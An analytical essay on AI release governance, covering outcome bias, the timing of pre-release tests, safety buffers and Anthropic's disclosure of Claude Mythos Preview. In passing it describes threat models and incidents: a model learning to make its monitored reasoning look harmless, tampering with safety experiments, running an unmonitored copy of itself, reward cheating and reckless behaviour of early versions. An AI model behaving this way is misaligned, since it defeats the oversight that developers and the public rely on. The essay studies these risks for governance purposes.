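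Theft of a model, for example, may go unnoticed because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and the thief may not use the copy for a long time. A lapse can also damage later measurements. If a developer accidentally trains a model on the reasoning that its monitors read, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks harmless. Every later test that relies on this reasoning then becomes less trustworthy, although the results may look better than before. Other harms are delayed because a person who got useful help with a weapon might not be ready to use it for years.

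To include such cases in the worked example, suppose that a dangerous model has a 40 per cent chance of causing harm in the period, and that people notice the harm half of the time. The chance of visible harm is still 20 per cent, so a model with a quiet record still has an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. But 20 of the 980 models with a quiet record have already done damage, so a company that said nothing had happened would have about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong.

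The missed step may have been one that would have detected harm. Anthropic learned of the reckless behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions largely because it was monitoring their internal use. With less monitoring, it would have had fewer incidents to report and its record would have looked cleaner. The absence of reported harm is weakest as evidence of safety when the developer skipped a review of its logs or its security.

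### How people judge decisions that turn out well

When people judge a decision, they tend to give too much weight to how it turned out and too little to what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In one, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students knew the odds, yet they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Eight of the students were later asked whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.

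Two of the five experiments included a skipped test. A woman had a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20 per cent. Even a positive X-ray would have raised the chance only to about 17 per cent, so the physician was right not to order one. On a scale from −30 to 30, 41 people rated this decision at −1.0 on average when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. When Baron and Hershey repeated the case with 29 people, the ratings were almost the same, at −10.5 and −11.0. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether people excuse a skipped test when the outcome is good.

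In both experiments, people gave much higher ratings to a physician who ordered the useless X-ray, even when the woman had cancer that the X-ray missed. This helps the developers' case, because people can overrate a procedure as well as an outcome. Some of the disapproval of a skipped step may be a reaction to the omission itself rather than to any danger it created.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between decks of cards for both of them. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing, but when both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less. The losing classmate had reasoned better, because losing with the unknown deck is a reason to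 switch, while winning with it is a reason to stay.

The main finding has held up in a much larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, on the same scale from −3 to 3. Neither study included a group that was told no outcome, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because success raised ratings and how much because failure lowered them. The "no harm done" defence benefits mainly from the increase after success.

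A near miss is harder to judge than a plain success, because chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, and rated both clearly differently from the one who had failed. In a second set of experiments, they gave everyone the same data on failures but told only some participants about earlier near misses. The participants who knew about the near misses felt safer and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

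Later work suggests that the reaction depends on how people interpret the event. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) describes some evidence from outside the laboratory, an analysis of problems on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

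Most of these findings are ratings of invented cases, so they give little idea of how strong the effect is inside an AI company. But they do suggest that a company that counts near misses as successes will become more confident after events it should treat as warnings.

### When a long record does count

Outcomes are still some evidence, and Baron and Hershey explained when it is right to use them. When outsiders do not know what a decision-maker knew, they can reasonably judge the decision partly by its result, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. Outsiders are often in this position with AI companies, and it would be odd to ignore a developer's history altogether. (Whether luck should affect blame, which philosophers call the problem of moral luck, is a separate question.) But a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision, because careless developers would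 usually have had one too.

A long record can be very strong evidence when the product stays the same, people use it constantly and failures are hard to miss, as with airliners. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Airbus A320 aircraft had completed more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. A thousand flights cannot justify confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type, but they need to support only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then help to support the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which staged deployment limits early risk while the record grows.

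AI developers can do something similar, and Anthropic took a step in that direction when it offered Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. But developers often release a model widely on the first day, as Google did with the upgraded Deep Think, and replace it before it has much of a record.

Safety engineers also ask for more than the absence of complaints before they accept a record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation for the two most demanding levels of safety: a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. An AI developer could adapt this by logging near misses and model changes, and by stating in advance what harm it would expect, and how soon, if the model were dangerous. If that harm then did not appear,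 outsiders would have a much better reason to be reassured.

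## Why tests are meant to come before the decision

Test results are useful only if they arrive while somebody can still act on them. A developer that tests a model before release can hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards. If the same test comes a month after release, the developer can still withdraw the model but cannot undo what happened in that month. This is the main weakness of the later-test argument, in which a company excuses skipping a test because the model passed it later.

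### The value of information

In decision theory, a test's value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after seeing the result instead of before. If no possible result would change the choice, the value is zero. The X-ray in Baron and Hershey's experiment had no such value, because even a positive result would have left cancer too unlikely to justify treatment.

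Suppose a company is about to release a model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000. A test would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, and the delay from running it before release would cause a loss of 1. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the test never flags a safe model.

If the company releases the model without testing it, the expected loss is 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20. If the company tests first and holds back any model that fails, only the dangerous models that pass the test do damage. They account for a fifth of the 20, or 4, and the delay adds 1, for a total of 5. The information from the test is therefore worth 16 to the company, or 15 after subtracting the loss from the delay.

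The company could also release the model at once and test it later. That avoids the delay, but a dangerous model will already have been in use when the test catches it. If a quarter of the harm is irreversible by then, the models that the test catches still add a quarter of 16, or 4, to the expected loss, for a total of 8. If all of the harm is irreversible, the late test prevents none of it and the expected loss is 20.

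| | Loss from dangerous models the test would miss | Loss from dangerous models the test would catch | Cost of delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Test before release | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Test after release, a quarter of the harm irreversible | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Test after release, all of the harm irreversible | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |

A model would pass the late test 98.4 per cent of the time, because 98 per cent of models are safe and another 0.4 per cent are dangerous but the test misses them. So a company that always tested too late to prevent harm could nearly always report that the test had confirmed its model was safe.

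Testing first is not always the better choice in this example. If f is the share of the harm that is irreversible when the result arrives, the expected loss from testing late is 4 + 16f. When f is below one sixteenth, this is less than the expected loss of 5 from testing first, so the company would do better to release the model and test it afterwards. If the chance of danger were below 1 in 800, a test before release would add more loss than it prevented, which is the low-risk argument in numerical form. False alarms would also add to the loss from testing first. If the test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe models, and each false alarm caused a further loss of 20 through delay, the expected loss would rise from 5 to about 6.

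### What a developer can undo

How much a late test matters depends mainly on how much of the harm the developer can still undo. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which discusses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, examines six ways in which a model used inside the company could make a later catastrophe more likely. One was that the model might tamper with a few important safety experiments. Anthropic expected that it could reverse most of this harm if it caught the tampering reasonably quickly, because one discovery would lead staff to search for similar attempts. Another was that the model might set up a lasting copy of itself that ran unmonitored on the company's systems. Anthropic thought that even one success of this kind could have serious consequences.

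Much of Anthropic's monitoring happens after the model has acted, which makes it a small-scale example of a late test. The company concluded that such monitoring is unsuitable for actions that cannot be undone, and that for those the company has to rely on measures that block the action beforehand.

Training can also make a problem harder to undo. Before it trained Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training tasks for flaws, such as ways to earn a reward by cheating. Staff found and fixed numerous problems but did not catch every faulty task before the model trained on it. A developer that finds such a flaw after training has to correct the model as well as the task.

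When outsiders misuse a model, the irreversible step may come long before any visible harm. A company can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back instructions the model has already given to someone who wants to build a weapon. Even if the attack is years away, a test run next month would be too late to keep the instructions from that person. A week's delay might therefore barely reduce the benefit of one kind of test but remove nearly all the benefit of another.

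### Pressure on the company and a chance for outsiders to object

Even if a developer could undo all the harm, it would still have reason to test first. After a release, the people who read the results have more to lose if the model fails. A bad result before release means a delay, but one after release may mean withdrawing a product from paying customers and admitting that the company exposed them to a danger it had promised to check for. Even honest staff may then look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one.

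Testing before the decision matters more when results need interpretation. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments of what models can do rely increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model had reached the top of many of the tests that give clear scores. Developers are also under pressure before a release, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's original framework, but they have more to lose once the model is released. This argument is about incentives, and I do not know how large the effect is in practice.

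Testing or publishing late also deprives outsiders of the chance to object in time. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's Risk Reports include the company's reasoning for continuing to develop and deploy its models. If outsiders can read that reasoning before a release, they can point out a mistake while the company can still change its plans. Afterwards, they have to persuade it to reverse its decision when customers may already depend on the model.

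In a 2026 letter published by Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether it would hold off on certain training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing three incidents. They cited OpenAI's pause in training as an example. If Anthropic agreed to wait, METR's findings could still affect what it did next.

Outsiders do not always get this chance, even when a developer meets every deadline in its framework. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers under version 3.0 of its policy, it gives them the Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board, and the reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside review before the board's review, but outside review would still come after the company's executives had approved the report.

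### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview led to a dispute about this kind of timing. On 24 February 2026, the company made an early version available for internal use after the 24-hour review described earlier. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect the same day. In the following weeks, Anthropic gave some outside partners access.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which other organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations. It said many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic published the system card and the *Alignment Risk Update* the same day. It concluded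 that the risk of the model acting against its makers' intentions was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Version 3.0 contained two rules that might have required this discussion earlier. The first required Anthropic to publish a discussion when it "publicly" deployed a model it had determined to be significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. The second required it to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models.

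A critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had probably broken the rule on public deployment. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest Risk Report. It also cited the rule in the system card, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. The critic saw no principled reason to count access for the 40 additional organisations as public but not access for the launch partners. A model that misbehaved on the launch partners' systems could damage much of the internet. The critic thought the natural dividing line was between use inside Anthropic and use by anyone else.

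A commenter who does not work at Anthropic replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the general public can use the model, which it could not. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied the system card passage from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. On this reading, the company was free to publish when it liked. In *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz also treated the risk update as "not strictly required", and thought Anthropic showed it was trustworthy by providing it.

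The system card supports both sides. In paraphrasing the rule, Anthropic wrote "release" where the policy has "publicly deploy", and it said it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, which fits the critic's reading. But it also wrote in one footnote that "the model has not been released", and in another it contrasted the model's limited release with "a full public release".

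I think the commenter has the better reading of "public", which does not ordinarily describe a group of hand-picked organisations. But the policy then had rules for internal use and public use, and none for giving a powerful model to outside companies. Another commenter complained that Anthropic had a habit of implying it would do something, then falling back on the literal wording when challenged. The July 2026 version of the policy still used "publicly deploy" in this rule without defining it there. So I doubt that the company broke the letter of the rule, but outsiders still got the risk discussion too late to object before the partners began using the model.

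The case under the 30-day rule is weaker, because the 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for that. According to the critic's post, if Anthropic had made the determination on the first day of internal use, the discussion would have been due by 25 March. Publication on 7 April was on time if the determination came after 8 March, or if Anthropic never made one.

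It is also unclear whether the model's risks were "significant" under the rule. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, which answered that there was a strong case for a breach. This was partly because the words "above and beyond" suggest a comparison with earlier models, so even a very low risk could qualify if it had clearly risen. The critic thought the wording was too ambiguous to support that conclusion. Anthropic has since reworded the rule to cover risks that "significantly exceed" those of models it has already analysed. This makes the comparison clearer, but the 30 days still start with the company's own determination.

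Anthropic admitted it was "not aware of the level of risk" posed by early versions when it first deployed them internally. This helps its case under the 30-day rule, since a company cannot report a determination it has not yet made. But it is also a good reason to require the determination before internal use starts. Mowshowitz called internal deployment potentially the most important decision point, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage without ever leaving the company.

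The timing seems to have caused no serious harm. Anthropic said the small pilot with outside partners had produced no reports of serious incidents related to alignment. Even the critic thought the details mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether the company can follow a checklist.

### Late tests and late reports

Critics accused Anthropic of delaying a report, but the company had run tests before internal use began. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the company's new 24-hour review as an important and overlooked detail.

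A late test is usually worse than a late write-up of a timely test, because the company makes its decision without the evidence. A late write-up only keeps the evidence from outsiders. In the worked example, a company that tested first and published months afterwards would still have an expected loss of 5, although it would miss any mistakes that outsiders might have caught.

Testing and reporting are not always easy to separate, because writing up the results can be part of assessing them, as it is at Anthropic. If a company decides before anyone has written up and criticised the findings, its leaders may have seen only the scores. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a missing report means a missing test, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

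A developer could solve much of this problem by publishing a short, dated summary when it makes its decision and the full report later. Anthropic's rule would have allowed this, since it let the company publish the discussion "in our System Card or elsewhere". Anthropic could reply that even a short notice in March would have alerted attackers to the model's abilities before the company's partners had fixed many flaws. This is a serious objection, but the policy lets the company redact information for public safety, and Anthropic could have shown a confidential version to a few independent reviewers.

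Much of the evidence in the *Alignment Risk Update* came from monitoring the model in internal use, which revealed behaviour that the 24-hour review had missed. Anthropic therefore could not have published the same discussion on 24 February, and an earlier version might well have been more reassuring and less accurate. But the company also decided to start internal use without some of the evidence that later proved most important.

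Anthropic has since built some delay into its regular reports. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a Risk Report may describe the state of affairs up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice. The next report used all 30 days, appearing on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long. When a model is already in internal use, the delay that allows a more thorough report also means that outsiders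 learn about the model later.

### When a delay improves the test

Developers can fairly reply that a strict deadline may lead to rushed tests that provide less useful information. When Anthropic abandoned its three-month testing interval in 2024, it explained that the interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

In the worked example, suppose a second delay, also costing 1, would let the company improve its test to catch 90 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80. If the company keeps the model unreleased in the meantime, the loss from missed models falls from 4 to 2, while the cost of delay rises from 1 to 2. The total falls from 5 to 4, so the company should wait.

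If the company releases the model first and runs the better test afterwards, a quarter of the harm is irreversible by the time of the test. The models that the test catches then account for losses of 4.5 and the ones it misses for losses of 2, for a total of 6.5. This is better than running the weaker test late (8) but worse than running it on time (5), so in this example the improvement in the test does not make up for its lateness.

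Delaying a test to improve it can therefore be justified if the developer makes no release decision that depends on the result in the meantime. "Release" should include internal use, and sometimes further training, because a model can do damage at those stages too. If Anthropic made no such decision during the three extra days it took in 2024, this argument would probably justify the delay. A developer that needs more time for a good test can postpone the decision too, so the test still comes first. Testing can also create hazards, so a developer may have good reason to wait until it can run a test safely.

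But some evidence is hard to get without using the model. Anthropic found that the long sessions on network-connected computers in which early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worst were hard to imitate in its automated tests. A company can then treat a limited release as a test before a wider one. Suppose a dangerous model could do at most 50 units of damage in a pilot, and the pilot would expose 80 per cent of dangerous models. The pilot would have an expected loss of 1, and the dangerous models it missed would add 4 after the wider release, for a total of 5, the same as for the laboratory test.

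This is a good argument for Anthropic's sequence of staff first, then partners, and later the public. But it holds only if the pilot can do little damage, and having few users does not guarantee that. The critic considered the launch partners close to the worst possible choice for a model that might be misaligned, because so much of the world's software depends on them. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. That advice would have been most useful from their first day of access, weeks before the public risk discussion appeared.

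## How skipped and late steps use up safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the point where a developer must act and the point where danger begins. Developers need one because they test a model's abilities only periodically, the tests take time to run, and the scores may be too low. If a framework required action only at the dangerous level, a model could reach that level between two tests and nobody would know until the next one.

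A careful developer therefore sets its trigger, the test result that obliges it to act, some way below the dangerous level. The gap, or buffer, has to be wide enough to cover several things at once:

growth between tests × growth during any delay × error in the last test < buffer

Each term is a multiple. A buffer of 6 means danger begins at six times the ability that sets off the trigger, and an error of 1.5 means the model was 1.5 times as able as its score indicated. The worst case is a model that was just below the trigger at the last test, because it can improve unnoticed until the next one.

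A late test leaves more time for the model's capabilities to grow, and a weak test measures them less accurately. Both increase how dangerous the model could become before anyone found out, though neither makes it more dangerous.

### Anthropic's interval and buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had an unusually explicit safety margin. Anthropic worried about overshooting a threshold during training, when tests are laborious. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

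Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. This was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could safely continue while staff ran them. Dividing six by four leaves a factor of only 1.5 for everything apart from scheduled growth. Anthropic meant this remainder to cover training during the tests and to help when a half-trained model performed below its potential. It also expected that it usually would not have to withdraw a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, "given the safety buffer". But a test that understated a model's ability by a factor of 1.5 could have used up the whole remainder.

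In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Its staff now had to informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing, and to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If they could not make that case, the company would treat the model as having passed it. The new version also said staff should ideally finish testing within about a month of reaching the trigger. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could set a smaller trigger than the usual fourfold increase in training, which is a sensible way to protect a thin margin.

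Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as its latest in December 2026, has no compute interval or numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic relies on Risk Reports every three to six months and extra analyses of some new models. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that enters internal use the day after that date could go about seven months before a regular report covers it. Anthropic also tests models when it releases them.

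Losing the compute interval matters more when progress speeds up, because a calendar interval stays the same length until somebody rewrites it. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a company whose effective compute grows ninefold in a year, and then 81-fold in a year at twice the pace. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the slower pace and ninefold, more than the old buffer, at the faster one. A fourfold compute trigger would have required new tests after about 7.6 months at the slower pace and 3.8 months at the faster one.

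### The arithmetic of delay

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the growth over t months is

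growth = 2^(t/3.6)

| Time since the last test | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold |
| 12 months | 10.1-fold |

A three-day delay, like the one Anthropic reported in 2024, adds about 2 per cent to a six-month interval. Extending the interval from three months to six adds as much time as thirty such delays, but only the delay was a breach.

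Testing more often also reduces the effect of skipping a round. If a company skips one round, growth between completed tests is 3.2-fold on a three-month schedule, compared with tenfold on a six-month schedule.

A six-month interval uses up more of the safety margin now than when Anthropic chose it. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole data set and 131 days for models since 2023. At those rates, growth over six months would be 1.9-fold or 2.6-fold. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, growth over the same period would be tenfold, and a company could exceed a sixfold buffer while meeting every deadline.

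Time horizons are an imperfect measure of danger. They mostly concern software tasks, and a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may grow at a different rate. Equal multiples also do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which the leading models have long passed, equal multiples matched roughly equal progress.

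Researchers are also more certain about how fast AI capabilities are growing than about how capable any one model is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. A company can therefore estimate fairly well how much capabilities will grow during a delay, even if it is unsure how large the safety margin was beforehand.

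### Two lapses that fit separately but not together

Suppose a company has a buffer of 6 and tests its model every six months, and the model scored just below the trigger on the last test. The company used weak elicitation in that test, which understated the model's ability by a factor of 1.5, and it runs the next test three months late.

| What happened | How far above the trigger the model could be | Inside a buffer of 6? |
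|---|---|---|
| No lapse | 3.2-fold | Yes |
| Next test three months late | 5.7-fold | Yes |
| Last test understated ability 1.5-fold | 3.2 × 1.5 = 4.8-fold | Yes |
| Both lapses | 5.7 × 1.5 = 8.5-fold | No |

If the company reviewed the lapses one at a time, it could truthfully report that neither had exceeded the margin. It would see the problem only by combining them. A buffer of 6 is about 2.6 doublings. The ordinary six months use 64 per cent of it, the delay uses 32 per cent and the weak test uses 23 per cent, for a total of 119 per cent.

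These figures only illustrate the mechanism. Anthropic defined its buffer in training compute, and there is no agreed way to convert that into time horizons. Its sixfold buffer and six-month interval also never applied together, because the version that lengthened the interval dropped the buffer.

The example also shows that whether a lapse matters depends on how much margin is left, as well as on the size of the lapse. With an accurate test, a buffer of 6 lasts about 9.3 months at METR's pace. After a test that understated ability 1.5-fold, it lasts 7.2 months. If the next round starts on time but takes a month to finish, the company gets its result after seven months, and a further delay of one week would exceed the buffer. A three-day delay is trivial when the margin is nearly full, but here it would use about half of what is left. The company may not realise this, because it may not know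 that the previous test understated ability.

Even after both lapses, most likely nothing goes wrong. Since 8.5 is about 1.4 times the buffer, the model could be dangerous only if its last score was within a factor of about 1.4 of the trigger. A company whose models scored much lower could repeatedly make both mistakes and have a safe outcome every time.

In the developer's favour, a good test renews the margin, so lapses accumulate only until the next reliable result. If the developer runs the late test with strong elicitation and the model is still below the trigger, the earlier lapses no longer reduce the room for growth in the next period. But a weak test does not fully renew the margin, even if the developer runs it on time.

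### Lapses with a common cause

A company could rightly blame bad luck for two lapses in the same period if the lapses were independent. If each had a 10 per cent chance of happening between one round of tests and the next, both would happen in 1 per cent of such periods.

Now suppose that a rushed launch dominates one period in ten. Each lapse has a 55 per cent chance of happening in those periods and a 5 per cent chance in the others. Each still happens 10 per cent of the time overall, but the two now happen together about 3 per cent of the time. With a third lapse of the same kind, such as an unfinished review, the chance of all three rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. A company that looked only at how often each lapse occurred would underestimate the chance of all three by a factor of about 17.

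One launch could cause several lapses. If the people who run the tests also have to prepare the release, they may leave out a slow elicitation technique, shorten the review, and start the next round of tests late because they are still dealing with problems in the released product. There is little public evidence about how often this happens inside AI companies.

The best evidence I know of partly counts against this. In 2024, Anthropic ran a test three days late to avoid running a weaker one, so a late test and a weaker test were partly alternatives.

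At METR's pace, a 1.5-fold error in a test uses up as much margin as a delay of about 2.1 months, so a company should be willing to wait several weeks to avoid one. A three-day delay would be worthwhile even if it made the result only slightly more than 2 per cent more accurate. But a company can wait for a better test only if it has some slack. If the launch date is fixed and staff are already working as fast as they can, the test may be both late and weak.

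Rapid progress can increase growth between tests, measurement error and delay, so all three are likely to be at their worst in the same months. When models improve quickly, they gain more ability between tests and also outgrow the tests themselves. In January, METR acknowledged that even its updated set of tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not complete. By November, Kinniment and colleagues warned in their title that the relevant abilities were "getting harder to measure". Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score gives little idea of how much more it can do, and writing harder tests takes time.

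### When nobody can measure the margin

Developers can object that this assumes the size of the buffer is known. In its first policy, Anthropic did not explain why it set the buffer at six rather than five or ten, except that the number had to exceed four. A year later, it called a precise buffer an "aspirational goal". If the number was partly a guess, it may seem unfair to accuse a company of using up 32 per cent of the buffer.

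I think the objection about precision is correct, but its conclusion is wrong, because even an arbitrary buffer lets staff add up lapses against a common limit. Without one, they have to judge each lapse separately, and small lapses will nearly always look harmless.

A company that doesn't know the size of its buffer also can't be sure that it is still inside it. Suppose the company knows only that the buffer is between 2 and 18, with equal multiples equally likely, so that 6 is the middle estimate. For a model that just stayed below the trigger, the chance of exceeding the buffer by the end of an ordinary six months is 21 per cent. A three-day delay raises this to 22 per cent, and a three-month delay raises it to 47 per cent. The weak test alone raises it to 39 per cent, and the weak test and three-month delay together raise it to 66 per cent. Every lapse therefore adds some risk, in proportion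 to its size, whereas if the buffer were known to be 6, a lapse would seem to add none until the total passed 6.

Whether a developer can call a skipped or late step "minimal risk" depends on what else it knows. It can usually say so of a three-day delay without knowing the exact buffer, because 2 per cent growth is small, unless other lapses have already used most of the margin. It can also say so with some confidence if its model is very far below the danger level, because even a large error would leave plenty of room.

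The claim is much weaker for a test with poor elicitation and no measured buffer, because the company then doesn't know how much margin it had or how much it has used. In 2024, Anthropic relied on abilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, which was reasonable at the time. "Probably small, but we could not measure it" would still have been more accurate than "minimal". The assumption of smooth improvement has also become less secure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

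Anthropic's 2024 policy had a better response to a margin that cannot be measured. It required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show that the model was far enough from the threshold. This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. If a developer instead excuses a lapse because nobody can measure the margin, everyone else bears the risk.

It can be hard to tell how much safety margin is left, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to make overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra noted that Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" this condition, but she concluded from METR's outside investigation that the company already had.

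*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even if that period were the right baseline, the range would include values on both sides of the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. When it is this uncertain which side of a threshold a company is on, the company cannot excuse a late or weak test by saying it was far from that threshold.

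A company in this position can still recover some safety margin by slowing down. At the end of that month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause gives the company more time to prepare for misuse by the public. It helps much less with the risks of internal use unless the company also slows training or internal deployment.

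## Blame and penalties for breaches that harmed no one

A company can skip a test and use up part of its safety margin without hurting anybody, while another company skips the same test and causes a disaster. Whether the lucky company deserves less blame is a version of an old problem in ethics. Courts have had to settle the related problem of what to do about trial mistakes that made no difference to the verdict.

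### Two careless drivers

In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers called "Moral Luck". Nagel described a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret and may never think of it again. Most people would also blame a driver who killed a child much more than an equally careless driver who met nobody.

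Nagel thought this reaction conflicted with a principle most people also accept, that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. Neither driver controlled where the child went. Nagel found the conflict hard to resolve because people also have little control over their temperament and the situations they face, so applying the principle strictly would rule out almost all blame.

Williams considered a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. He observed that the driver will feel "agent-regret", which a bystander would not, and that we would think less of a driver who got over it too easily. Results can therefore matter to the person who caused them even when that person is not to blame.

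Some philosophers accept that results change blame. Michael Moore argues that people feel much guiltier about a death than about a near miss, and he treats such feelings as evidence of what they deserve. But on his view carelessness itself deserves some blame, so a driver who neglects his brakes is to blame even if he hits no one, and killing a child would add to that blame.

Others think that results change only what someone owes afterwards. The driver who killed a child owes the family an apology and compensation, while the lucky driver has nobody to compensate. Susan Wolf's view is close to this. She considers the two drivers equally blameworthy, but thinks the unlucky one would show a serious failing by taking no more responsibility than the lucky one.

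Michael Zimmerman goes further and argues that the two drivers are equally to blame, without qualification. The unlucky driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but his degree of responsibility is the same. Norvin Richards explains that people still react so differently to the two drivers because we rarely know exactly how carelessly someone drove, and a collision suggests that the driving was bad. Once we know directly how careless a driver was, the result should stop mattering.

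None of these philosophers supports the outcome argument's premise that blame requires harm. Even Moore, who is the most lenient toward careless companies that cause no harm, would blame them for their carelessness. The philosophers disagree about how much more blame a company deserves when its carelessness does cause harm.

### Whether a risk can wrong someone it does not hurt

Apart from whether the company deserves blame, the people it exposed to danger may have a complaint of their own, even if they never learn of the danger. Suppose somebody points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger sleeps on. Most people would say the gunman wronged the stranger, although the stranger is no worse off in any ordinary sense.

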